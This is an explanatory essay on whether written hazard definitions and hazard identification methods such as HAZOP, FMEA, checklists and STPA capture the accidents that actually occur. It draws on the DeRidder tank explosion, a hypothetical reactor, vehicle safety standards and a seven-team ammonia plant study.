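# Do written hazard definitions capture the hazards that actually occur?

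## What a written hazard definition is and how an accident can fall outside it

A hazard definition is a written statement of what counts as a source of harm. It may appear in a standard, a regulation or a company's own safety documents. Engineers use it to list what could go wrong with a plant or product, then work down the list choosing protections. Chemical works, offshore platforms, weapons programmes and nuclear power stations all depend on such lists. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to write their own, though Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that the safety arguments written for AI systems differ considerably from established practice in hazard and risk assessment. Protections chosen from a list guard only against the hazards on it, so it matters how often the list covers the accidents that actually happen.

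On 8 February 2017 a 100,000-gallon storage tank exploded at the Packaging Corporation of America's (PCA) pulp and paper mill in DeRidder, Louisiana. The explosion killed three people and injured seven, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) investigation report, *Non-Condensable Gas System Explosion at PCA DeRidder Paper Mill* (2018). The mill was in its annual shutdown, and contract workers were welding on a water pipe that ran above the tank but was not connected to it. The tank contained about ten feet of "foul condensate", mostly water with a layer of flammable turpentine floating on it, according to ISHN's *Workers tested for flammable atmosphere but...*. At about eight that morning a PCA employee checked the area around the pipe with a gas detector and found nothing flammable. The employee did not test inside the tank, according to Safety+Health's *CSB releases final report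 on 2017 hot work explosion in Louisiana*. Three hours later the tank exploded, flew over a six-storey structure and landed about 375 feet away.

The tank belonged to the mill's "non-condensable gas system". PCA had never carried out a process hazard analysis of that system, so it had no written list of the system's hazards. CSB listed this first among four failures in *Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Investigation Report into February 8, 2017 Explosion*. The others were ineffective safeguards, a design that let extra air into the tank, and the lack of anyone with clear responsibility for running the tank.

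### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, or a state of a system that can lead to harm. At DeRidder, the hazard was turpentine vapour mixed with air inside the tank. A scenario describes a path from a first event to the harm. In the DeRidder scenario, air enters the tank, the mixture becomes flammable, a spark from the welding reaches it, and the explosion kills the people working above. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A safeguard is anything that breaks the path or limits the damage, such as a tank design that keeps air out or a rule to test for gas before welding.

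Hazard analysis is a structured study that lists hazards and scenarios and assigns safeguards to them. Its scope is the kinds of cause, harm, system and activity that the analysts have agreed to consider. The design basis is the set of events that a plant must be built to withstand, such as a flood up to a given height. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, tells operators in *Hazard Identification* (2012) to study worst cases as well as the events in the design basis. A plant can therefore meet every design requirement and still be unable to withstand an event that its analysts listed.

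### What four definitions of a hazard let in

Hazard definitions have no single agreed wording. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is guidance for people who draft international standards. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, sets the practice for American military systems, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to it in a May 2026 instruction. John Thomas wrote the chapter on definitions in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for a method of analysis that treats safety as a control problem. NOPSEMA's guidance gives a fourth wording.

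| Text | A hazard is | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | a "potential source of harm" | injury or damage to health; damage to property or the environment |
| Department of Defense | a "real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" | death, injury, occupational illness; damage to equipment, property or the environment |
| *STPA Handbook* | a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment | any loss a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including a failed mission or leaked information |
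| NOPSEMA | a "situation with the potential for causing harm" | harm to human health or safety |

The same accident can fall inside one hazard definition and outside another. A spill that poisons a river but injures nobody is covered by the current ISO/IEC and military definitions but not by NOPSEMA's. It was also outside the first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which limited harm to physical injury and damage to health or property, until a committee revised the wording. A leak of confidential data fits easily only under the *STPA Handbook*'s definition, and only if the stakeholders name that loss before the analysis starts. Thomas advises analysts to record any loss they explicitly exclude.

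A definition can also exclude intentional harm. The military standard refers to an "unplanned" event and an "unintentional" death, so on a plain reading it excludes sabotage, although the Department of Defense explicitly includes environmental damage from planned events. The ISO/IEC definition has no such limit, but the ISO/IEC procedure only calls for identifying hazards that arise from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. A hazard can therefore meet the definition and still fall outside the search. ISO/IEC explain that "safe" means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", and that people who take it to mean protected from all hazards have misunderstood the word.

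Definitions also differ on whether a hazard is a thing or a state. ISO/IEC defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so an analyst following it could list turpentine for every vessel that contains any. Thomas would not, because he defines a hazard as a condition to be prevented, which excludes any state the system must be in to do its job, such as an aircraft being in flight. If the tank normally held some turpentine, the hazard under his definition would be the flammable mixture above the liquid. He also excludes component faults such as "brake failure", which he treats as causes to be found in a later step, and conditions beyond the designers' control, such as the wind that carries a toxic cloud towards a town. Of the four, the *STPA Handbook* has the broadest definition of harm but the tightest restrictions on what counts as a hazard.

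### One entry, from the definition to the incident report

If PCA had done the analysis and someone had proposed the entry "flammable vapour in the foul condensate tank", that entry would still have had to get through a series of steps before it could protect a welder.

An accident can fall outside a hazard definition, first, because the rules do not cover the equipment involved. The process safety management regulations of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, did not apply to the gas system that included the tank, as CSB explained in a statement carried by KATC's *CSB undefined job roles turpentine led to PCA explosion that killed 3* (2018). PCA could have followed the same practices voluntarily but did not. American Press' *Final report released on DeRidder plant explosion* mentions a 2002 recommendation to extend the rules to atmospheric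 storage tanks connected to a covered process, which would have included this tank. Hazards can also be missed when a plant is divided into sections for study. NOPSEMA advise operators who do this to study the interfaces separately, and at DeRidder the danger came from the closeness of two separate systems, the water pipe and the tank.

Next the team has to think of the scenario. NOPSEMA warns about incomplete descriptions of the facility and about "corporate blindness", the habit of assuming that systems and procedures always work as intended. At DeRidder the valve between the tank and the turpentine recovery system had been closed for months. A team working from a drawing that showed the valve open would have expected turpentine to leave the tank, and might not have written the entry.

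Analysts can still remove an entry at the screening stage if they judge the hazard too unlikely or too mild. NOPSEMA's formal safety assessment covers only "major accident events", those with the potential to kill more than one person, and leaves lesser hazards to the operator's general safety management system. The tank scenario would have been severe enough to include, but analysts might have judged it too unlikely because it needs a flammable mixture and an ignition source at the same moment. NOPSEMA reports that operators have dismissed such combinations as "non-credible" or as "double jeopardy", and that a low likelihood estimate often depends on assuming that existing controls work very well. This reasoning is circular because analysts remove the entry on the assumption that the controls work, which leaves nobody with a written reason to maintain them.

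Some industries screen hazards with numerical thresholds. The Department of Defense labels a mishap "improbable" when its probability is generally below one in a million, but an improbable mishap that could kill somebody is still rated "medium" risk and is not dropped. By contrast, Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, of the reactor maker Westinghouse, write that older nuclear plants typically dropped external hazards that contributed less than one in a million per year to core damage frequency, the expected yearly rate of accidents that damage the reactor core. They add that the corresponding frequency from internal events is typically at least ten times lower at newer designs. A fixed cut-off therefore suits newer designs less well. A hazard just under the cut-off would add at most a tenth to the risk at an imaginary plant with a total core damage frequency of one in 100,000 per year. The old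 rule would also drop that hazard at a plant with a total of one in a million, where it could double the risk.

Hazards that survive screening receive safeguards, but these can get weaker while the hazard stays on the list. ISO/IEC and the Department of Defense both rank safeguards, with designing the hazard out at the top and instructions to people at the bottom. The Department of Defense adds that programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. In practice, testing for gas before welding takes a few minutes, whereas keeping air out of the tank costs money.

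Most workers see the entry only in the procedure, which is shorter than the analysis behind it. If "flammable vapour in the foul condensate tank" in the analysis becomes "check the work area for flammable gas" in the procedure, the location is lost, and an employee can carry out the check properly in the wrong place. The test at DeRidder fits that description, although the procedure there was not based on an analysis.

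The incident report comes last and feeds the next hazard list. NOPSEMA recommends checking a new analysis against past accidents, but warns that they are unlikely to represent the full range of what could happen. The usefulness of this check depends on how investigators classify each accident. If DeRidder is filed under "welding", the next team will be reminded about welding, but perhaps not about tanks that nobody is responsible for. The Department of Defense tries to keep hazards from being lost at any step by using a closed-loop tracking system, which records each hazard with its risk assessments, its safeguards, the evidence that they work and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. Such a system is good at keeping recorded hazards from being dropped unnoticed, but it can't track a hazard that nobody recorded.

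### Four outcomes

When an accident has happened and a written account exists to compare it with, four questions in order will sort it.

- Is the accident of a kind that the written definition admits? If not, it was out of scope.
- If it is, did the analysts list the scenario? If they never thought of it, they missed it.
- If they did consider it, did they then drop it, or rate it too low, as not credible or not severe? In that case it was screened out.
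- If it stayed on the list, the accident was listed but not controlled: its safeguards were absent or they failed.

The written account has a gap only when a hazard was out of scope, missed or screened out. When the hazard was listed but not controlled, the document was correct, and the problem was what people did about it or had the means to do. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, since better brainstorming will not help a plant whose managers read the correct warning and left the valve shut.

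In its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws part of this distinction by separating "completeness uncertainty" in a risk analysis from uncertainty about the model or the numbers that go into it. A draft of that guidance gave two examples: phenomena that nobody has recognised, and factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for treating. An unrecognised phenomenon corresponds to a missed accident. A known but untreated factor is out of scope if the analysts excluded it at the start and screened out if they set it aside later, but a published analysis does not always show which they did.

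How an accident is classified also depends on which document it is compared with. The DeRidder explosion was outside the scope of OSHA's process safety rules. Judged by that morning's gas test, though, it was closer to listed but not controlled, because whoever ordered the test plainly had flammable gas in mind and the test did not reach the gas. Both classifications are correct, so a count of accidents by outcome means little unless the person counting says which document they used.

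### The coverage fraction

Coverage is the share of actual accidents whose scenario is in the written analysis. If O, M, S and L stand for the numbers of accidents that were out of scope, missed, screened out and listed but not controlled, then

coverage = L / (O + M + S + L).

Suppose that of 20 accidents, 5 were out of scope, 4 were missed by the analysts, 3 were screened out, and 8 were listed but not controlled. If only the listed accidents count as captured, coverage is 8/20, or 40%. The 3 screened-out accidents can also be counted, because the analysts did think of them, which raises coverage to 11/20, or 55%. Leaving out the 5 accidents that the analysts were never asked to consider raises these two figures to 8/15 (53%) and 11/15 (73%). Coverage for the same 20 accidents can therefore range from 40% to 73%, depending on these two choices.

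Coverage is also biased against the analysts, because it counts only accidents that happen. If analysts list a scenario and it is then controlled well, it produces no accident and is not counted. Suppose that safeguards at the same invented plants had prevented 80 further accidents, all of them on the list. The analysts would have foreseen 88 events out of 100, but coverage would still be 40%. Low coverage therefore shows that the accidents that still happen tend to come from outside the list, but it does not show that the list was poor.

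### Broad and narrow wording

A more basic weakness of the fraction is that whoever writes the list can raise it by writing vaguely. "Loss of containment", the process industry's term for anything escaping from the vessel or pipe meant to hold it, covers nearly every leak. A plant with that one entry would score very well on leaks, but the entry would give little guidance beyond suggesting isolation valves and a way out. NOPSEMA says that even "corrosion", as a cause of loss of containment, may be too generic, and that analysts may need to record where the corrosion can occur, in what circumstances and how fast.

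Precision has its own cost. The DeRidder entry could take several forms:

- explosion at the mill;
- ignition of flammable vapour in a storage tank;
- ignition of turpentine vapour in the foul condensate tank during welding above it;
- ignition of that vapour by molten slag from the welding.

The first version would match the accident and many others, but it gives a supervisor nothing to act on. The third identifies the tank to test or drain before anyone starts welding. The fourth is the most exact, but it might not match the accident at all, because CSB could not establish what ignited the vapour and offered sparks or slag only as possibilities. A team that had written the fourth version and caught the slag would have protected the welders against only one ignition source. Trevor Kletz in effect recommended the third version over the fourth when he wrote in *Learning from Accidents* that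 once vapour and air mix in the flammable range, "a source of ignition is liable to turn up". CSB printed this remark on the cover of its report.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Thomas warns that naming component faults at the start will "overly restrict" the analysis and lead people to overlook less obvious causes, but he also rejects "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" as too vague. He has analysts begin with a short list of system-level hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, and split them into finer ones later where that helps. This is sensible for analysis, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring coverage, because an accident may match a system-level hazard without matching any of the finer ones.

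Coverage, the share of accidents that match a written scenario, depends on how finely the scenarios are described and on what counts as a match. A percentage reported without its matching rule is close to meaningless. Two reviewers could compare the same analysis with the same 20 accidents and report 40% and 80% if the first requires a scenario to name the right tank and the second requires only the right kind of accident. A reasonable rule is to count an accident as listed only if a competent reader could have told from the written scenario which safeguard to provide and where. Applying this rule still takes judgement, and reviewers will sometimes disagree.

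## How hazard identification methods decide what counts as a hazard

The method analysts choose largely determines which scenarios they write down and in how much detail. Some methods start from the ways a process could depart from its design. Others start from parts that could break, accidents that have already happened, or commands that could be dangerous. The starting point affects which hazards analysts are likely to notice or miss.

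A hypothetical reactor in a chemical plant illustrates this. A pump sends a reagent from a storage tank along a feed line into the reactor, where it reacts with the liquid already there and gives off heat. A stirrer mixes the batch, and cold water in a jacket around the reactor carries the heat away. A computer, called the controller, reads the level and temperature in the reactor and runs the pump until the level reaches a set point. A separate switch cuts the pump's power if the level goes too high. The reaction needs a temperature of about 60 °C.

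### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team's search for ways in which a process could deviate from what its designers intended. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, calls it the most commonly used method of process hazard analysis in the world. The team divides the plant into "nodes", such as a pipe or a vessel. In each node it combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with parameters such as flow, temperature and pressure. The team then brainstorms what could cause each deviation, works out where it would lead and notes the safeguards against it. A few rows for the reactor might look like this:

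| Node | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed line | No flow | Pump stops | Incomplete batch |
| Feed line | More flow | Pump runs too fast | More heat than the jacket can remove |
| Feed line | Reverse flow | Pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | Reactor contents reach the storage tank |
| Reactor | More level | Controller does not stop the pump | Overflow |
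| Reactor | Less temperature | Too much cooling water | Unreacted reagent builds up |

The danger in the last row is the least obvious because it comes from a reactor being too cold. The reaction slows down and the reagent accumulates, so a large amount can react at once when the batch warms up. The University of Michigan (2021) describes a batch that had cooled too far, to 25 °C, when the feed of a reagent resumed. By the end of the feed, the available cooling could no longer control the temperature. The reactor exploded, and its top landed about 150 metres away. The explosion injured nobody but cost more than £2 million. A HAZOP team has to discuss "less temperature" whether or not anyone is worried about it, which is the method's great advantage over asking experts what concerns them.

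The team still has to recognize the hazard that a prompt points to. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues write in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that HAZOP covers deviations with a high level of completeness, but that finding the hazards depends critically on the skill of the leader and the team. A team without a chemist might write "slower reaction, lower output" beside "less temperature" and move on. They also point out that the same scenario tends to come up several times, as overfilling does here under both "more flow" and "more level". This gives the team a second chance to spot it but makes the meetings tedious.

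Dividing the plant into nodes makes combined failures harder to find. A reactor might cope with weak cooling water flow or a slightly fast feed pump, but not with both. A team studying the feed line will tend to assume that the cooling jacket works, and a team studying the jacket will tend to assume a normal feed rate. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, describes this difficulty and suggests adding a "global node" for the whole process, though he does not think it guarantees that a team will find such scenarios. He adds that designers usually arrange a plant so that a major accident needs several failures, so dismissing combinations as not credible is most likely to exclude the worst accidents from the analysis.

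This is hard to fix with more effort because there are so many combinations. A team that has listed 30 separate events has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples. Discussing each combination for two minutes would take about 150 hours. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, recommend limiting sessions to half a day because people tire, so the combinations alone would fill more than 37 four-hour sessions.

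A HAZOP can also miss hazards that arise during start-up and maintenance. A HAZOP of the reactor in normal operation would list the high-level switch as a safeguard against overflow, but a technician who bypasses the switch to test the pump would remove that safeguard. Teams can cover such cases by applying guide words to the steps of a procedure as well as to pipes. But when Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies, they found that the treatment of start-up, shutdown and maintenance varied, and they judged some companies' procedures deficient in this respect.

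### FMEA

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, the engineers write down the ways it can fail, called failure modes, and how each one affects the rest of the system. The reactor's pump could fail to start, fail to stop, or leak at the seal. The level sensor could give no reading, read too high, or stick at a low value.

FMEA reliably finds the stuck sensor because the sensor has its own row in the analysis. If the sensor sticks at a low level, the controller keeps the pump running, and only the high-level switch prevents an overflow. A HAZOP team could reach the same scenario through "more level", but only if somebody remembered that sensors can stick. Pasman and Rogers regard FMEA as an addition to HAZOP because it supplies information about how often equipment fails.

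This method is also weak on combined failures, since the engineers usually work through one failure at a time. The sensor and the switch are each listed as the other's backup, so both rows look acceptable. If the two devices share a power supply, one fault disables both. The engineers would see this only if they gave the supply its own row and followed its effects to every device. The *STPA Handbook* describes a 2013 case in which an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke after such a malfunction, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves could not move.

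More fundamentally, FMEA misses hazards that arise when every part works as specified. Suppose the controller is specified to run the pump whenever the level is below the set point, with no condition on temperature. The batch cools to 25 °C during a pause, and the controller then restarts the feed. The pump, sensors and software are all working correctly, so there is no failure to enter in the table, but the reactor is heading toward the same kind of explosion as the one in Michigan.

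NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the lander's legs produced false signals when they unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) notes that the software in a spacecraft case "worked as designed" and that its behaviour matched none of the component failures engineers had defined.

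Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, concludes from such cases that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety" and that FMEA is not appropriate for safety analysis. Her first point is right, but the second goes too far. Although FMEA is not enough on its own, it easily finds hazards that are also failures, such as a stuck level sensor. A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, criticizes reliability methods in much the same way but still lists FMECA, a close relative of FMEA, among the methods that find unsafe failures.

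### Checklists and what-if questions

Checklists and what-if sessions draw more directly on experience. A checklist is a set of prompts, usually compiled from past accidents and known good practice. In a what-if session, the team asks open questions about the plant, such as "what if a driver unloads the wrong chemical into the storage tank?" An FMEA of the reactor would have no row for this mistake because no component has failed, but anyone who has seen a wrong delivery would raise it within minutes. A HAZOP team can find it through the guide word "other than", but a what-if team can find it without first going through all the other deviations.

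A short checklist is usable but leaves out more of what a team might forget, while a long one can be impractical. Baybutt mentions a published checklist with 46 pages of questions and argues that applying it throughout a study would cause so much repetition and fatigue that the benefit would disappear.

The main limitation concerns hazards that nobody has met before. Wu and Lind (2017) warn in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* that methods based on observed plant behaviour or historical accidents may have difficulty with these. People can even treat a long run of successes as evidence against a real hazard. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) discusses a unit that exploded during start-up with its vent valve shut, after it and a similar unit had been through 6,000 successful start-ups. IChemE asks what the manager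 would have said if someone had called the procedure unsafe beforehand.

Six thousand successful start-ups are weaker evidence of safety than they sound. If each start-up had a one in 2,000 chance of causing an explosion, there would still be about a 5% chance of completing 6,000 without one. According to the discussion, a better study would have foreseen the closed valve, but perhaps not the "diesel effect", in which compression heats a mixture until it ignites. The team might have concluded that a closed valve would only make a relief valve open. The accident could then easily have been classified as screened out rather than missed, although the same explosion would have occurred.

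### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as injury or damage to the reactor, and then on the system states that could lead to those losses, such as "the reactor contains more unreacted reagent than the cooling can handle". Next they draw a control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback between people and components. In the reactor, the controller commands the pump and receives the level and temperature, while an operator supervises the controller.

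For each command the analysts ask when it would be unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* gives four ways, shown here for the command "run the pump":

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Not given | No hazard found, because the batch only waits |
| Given | The pump runs while the batch is too cold to react |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pump starts before the stirrer |
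| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The pump runs after the batch has its full amount |

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. A broken temperature sensor could explain the second row, but so could a gap in the controller's specification, which the FMEA could not include as a cause. The controller may also send a command to heat the batch and then operate as if the heating had worked. The handbook describes this as a common flaw, especially where no feedback shows whether an earlier command succeeded. STPA works back from the dangerous command to any cause, including those that involve no broken part, whereas an FMEA works forward from broken parts to their effects.

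STPA also handles safeguards differently. Thomas tells analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The last row of the table would therefore stay even with the high-level switch. This avoids the circular reasoning that can remove hazards at the screening stage, but it makes the list longer, and somebody still has to decide which entries to fund first.

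A control structure can include managers and regulators, so the method can identify organisational causes that are hard to describe as a deviation or a broken part. Pasman and Rogers list human error and organisational failure among HAZOP's recognised weaknesses. Kletz (2003), in *The Management of Organisational Change*, writes that the process industries began to control changes to plant after the 1974 Flixborough explosion, but that several decades passed before anyone realised that organisational changes needed systematic study too.

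The 1984 release of toxic gas at Bhopal, India, shows why these causes matter. In Leveson's account, water leaked into a tank of methyl isocyanate while a worker was washing pipes, but she argues that this chain of events explains little. To cut costs, management had eliminated the job of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. The tank's refrigeration unit was disconnected, the scrubber was out of service and the flare tower was not working. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in 10,000 demands. That figure does not hold if one decision to save money can disable all four, and a table that lists the safeguards one by one does not show this possibility.

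STPA analysts can still miss organisational causes if they draw too little of the control structure. The handbook requires only one controller, one command and one controlled process to start, so a team could stop at the pump software and never include the manager who sets the production schedule. The handbook also acknowledges that a control structure does not typically show how close components are to each other or how fire spreads. An STPA team at DeRidder could have caught the danger by treating "authorise welding" as a command, but a diagram of the tank's own controls would not have shown the water pipe above the tank.

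### Road vehicles that work as designed

In the examples so far, analysts could have added the missing hazard without changing the definition of a hazard, but the car industry had to add a second standard. The original standard, ISO 26262, was first published in 2011 and covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Engineers identify possible malfunctions, such as braking without a command, and consider each in different driving situations. They rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could control it. The combined rating determines how strict the development process must be.

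Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking. Its camera meets its specification and its software contains no errors, but a white lorry against a bright sky does not give enough contrast for the software to recognise an obstacle. The engineers set a high threshold for recognition because a lower one would make the car brake for shadows. The car does not brake and hits the lorry. If nothing has malfunctioned, there is no hazard as ISO 26262 defines it, and the standard explicitly excludes the nominal performance of such systems.

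ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers this excluded class of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses harm that occurs because the intended function, or its implementation, is inadequate for some situation, as well as harm from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as the bright sky, that expose the inadequacy. The standard also separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Its goal is to reduce both, so testing has to include a search for situations that nobody has listed.

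Which of the two standards covers the crash depends on how the requirements document words the design intent. If the intent is "brake for vehicles ahead", the crash looks like a malfunction, but if it is "brake for objects that the software recognises with high confidence", the car did what its designers intended. Before the second standard existed, such a crash could fall outside both the definition and the analysis, however careful the engineers were.

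Even together, the two standards cover only part of what can go wrong with a car. Both address harm to people, and they leave deliberate attacks to a separate cybersecurity standard. The *STPA Handbook* describes rental cars in Washington state with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the devices worked as designed and disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. This is a loss under the handbook's definition, but it would not count under either car safety standard because nobody was hurt.

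### Why completeness cannot be proved from inside an analysis

People who work on hazard analysis disagree about whether it can be complete, but they mostly mean different things by "complete". Bennett (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, quotes Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University, who finds it "very odd" that people call completeness impossible. He argues that any decent method comes with a test of relative completeness, usually an informal one. Baybutt, however, writes that no method can identify all the accidents that could occur in a process.

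Relative completeness means that the analysts have answered every question their method generates. A HAZOP team with two nodes, four parameters and seven guide words has 56 combinations and can show that it considered them all. The *STPA Handbook* goes further and calls its four kinds of unsafe command "provably complete". This is reasonable within limits, because a command is either given or not given, and one that is given can be wrong in itself, come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time.

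But the proof covers only the kinds of unsafe command. The analysts still have to supply the commands and the situations in which each would be unsafe. If eight yes-or-no conditions matter to the reactor, such as whether the stirrer is running, there are 256 possible situations. With four kinds of unsafe command, that makes 1,024 cases for the pump alone. If the team has not thought of a ninth condition, it can judge all 1,024 cases correctly and still miss the accident that happens.

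The same argument applies to every method. To prove that a list contains every possible scenario, somebody would have to compare it with the full set of possible scenarios, which nobody has. A team works from a model of the plant, such as a drawing, a parts list or a control diagram. It can prove that it has covered the model, but it cannot use the model to prove that the model is complete. An impurity that makes the reagent decompose at 60 °C appears on none of the reactor's drawings, so the team can fill in every box in the table without considering it. Pasman and Rogers recall a related warning from Kletz that some serious conditions cannot be read from a drawing and come up only because a team member knows about them. Baybutt adds that people periodically discover new phenomena, which no earlier analysis could have covered.

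Evidence of a gap therefore has to come from outside the analysis, for example from a laboratory test, an accident at another plant or a different team. *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator* proposes comparing a HAZOP with established lists of scenarios, such as API RP 14C, an American Petroleum Institute document on offshore safety systems. This helps catch omissions, but a perfect score would only show that the HAZOP is as complete as the list. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor proposes a more achievable goal, which is for analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

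Repeating the analysis helps less when every study misses the same kinds of hazard. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* argues for a series of studies over the life of a project, and assumes for the sake of argument that each finds 95% of the hazardous events. If the misses were independent, two studies would leave only 0.25% unfound. But suppose these studies cannot reveal 3% of the events. Each could still find 95%, but two would leave about 3.04% unfound, and a hundred more would still leave 3%. The article's advice to look "in different ways" is therefore more important than its advice to look several times.

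Even then, an accident missing from an analysis does not prove that the team did bad work. Baybutt's reasons for missing accidents cover all the ways an accident can fall outside a written account. A company may set a scope that excludes ladder falls or chemicals that the regulations do not cover. A team may miss a scenario because it does not know about a failure mechanism, or because it copies its findings from one process line to another that looks identical but lacks a relief device. It may screen out high temperatures because previous ones did no harm. Managers may also accept a risk that the team correctly identified, or the accident may happen before a scheduled repair is done.

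### Whether only a system approach can be complete

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They say existing methods such as HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness and "only a system approach can provide completeness on plant, people, and procedures". A system approach here means studying the equipment, the people and how they work together, whereas most HAZOPs concentrate on the equipment.

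The claim is largely right if "completeness" means that all three appear in the analysis. The cold restart, the bypassed switch and the eliminated supervisor all involve people or procedures, and an analysis limited to pipes will tend to leave them out. But if "completeness" means that the analysis contains every scenario, the claim is wrong, because even a model of the whole system can omit some. For example, adding the operator and the manager to the model does not reveal an unknown impurity in the reagent.

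Pasman and Rogers, two of the paper's own contributors, write that STPA can in principle find every possible loss of control, but that people who apply it at a low level and build upwards easily get lost in "a myriad of details", and that adequate software is still lacking. Automation has not removed the problem. They report that only about 10 to 30% of the output from one program that generated HAZOP scenarios was correct and useful, although developers of other systems claim much better results. A very long list of scenarios can be almost as hard to use as an incomplete one, because engineers have to find the serious entries among the rest.

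The opposing view is that a HAZOP is sufficient if the team does it well, and this view has more merit than the claim by Cameron and colleagues suggests. Teams can apply guide words to procedures, add a global node and invite the operators who run the night shift. Kletz devoted a chapter of *Computer Control and Human Error* (1995) to HAZOPs of computer-controlled plants. Baybutt lists reasons why accidents are missed but still considers process hazard analysis the best tool available. The two views also overlap. Pasman and Rogers describe Blended Hazid, a method developed by Cameron's group that covers plant, people and procedures but builds on HAZOP and FMEA. In *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues tried Blended Hazid alongside FMEA and STPA on the start-up of a heat exchanger.

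The claim that a HAZOP is "sufficient if done well" is difficult to test. If every missed accident counts as proof that the team did the HAZOP badly, no evidence could show that a good HAZOP is insufficient. An independent check on quality would help, but Rushton and colleagues found that some companies recorded only the items that led to an action, which makes it hard to tell later what the team discussed and dismissed. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) write in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that studies made after incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. All three also worked on the 2017 paper, so this is not an independent verdict on it, and the figure does not show how much of the shortfall comes from the method and how much from the people using it.

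Judging by logic alone, a system approach should cover a broader range of hazards than a conventional HAZOP, but neither can be assumed to find them all. Time is usually limited, so the practical choice is what to examine next. If a plant already has a competent HAZOP of its reactor in normal operation, a day spent on the start-up procedure and the controller's commands would probably reveal more than going through the same drawings again.

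## Experiments in which different teams or methods analyse the same system

One way to find gaps in a hazard list is to have a second team analyse the same system and compare the two lists. A real hazard that appears on only one list is a gap in the other. Researchers have tried this at chemical plants, in health services and on a defence contract. The teams generally agreed on the largest accidents but agreed much less on the causes and on how likely or severe each accident would be.

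### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

In the European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams each analysed the same ammonia storage plant (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The plant could hold 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one large tank and 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the plant once, but each chose its own method. According to *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, also by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, no two teams used exactly the same method. The methods included HAZOP, national checklists and the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), which adds prompts to an ordinary what-if session.

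All seven teams identified the most severe accidents, but each selected some scenarios that others did not. The agreement is not very impressive, because the common scenarios were events such as "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, which is almost as broad as "loss of containment". Anyone who knew that the tank held 15,000 tonnes of ammonia would probably list its rupture. There was also no independent list of important events to check against, so an event could count as important partly because every team had listed it. The project did not publish the teams' reports, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the full lists overlapped.

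The teams meant different things by "catastrophic rupture". Some assumed that the tank released all its ammonia at once, as if the tank had vanished. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof failed. A simple comparison of lists would have counted these as a match.

The teams then calculated the danger to people nearby. Not every team produced every figure, but those that did were often far apart:

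| Result | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average radius of the area where the yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Distance at which ammonia from a ruptured pressurised tank could kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| The same distance for a ruptured ship's tank | 65 m | 10,000 m |
| People affected by an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year | 20 | 2,000 |

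The last row uses an invented population that the organisers made denser than the real one. The distances are more worrying because planners use such figures to decide where people can live.

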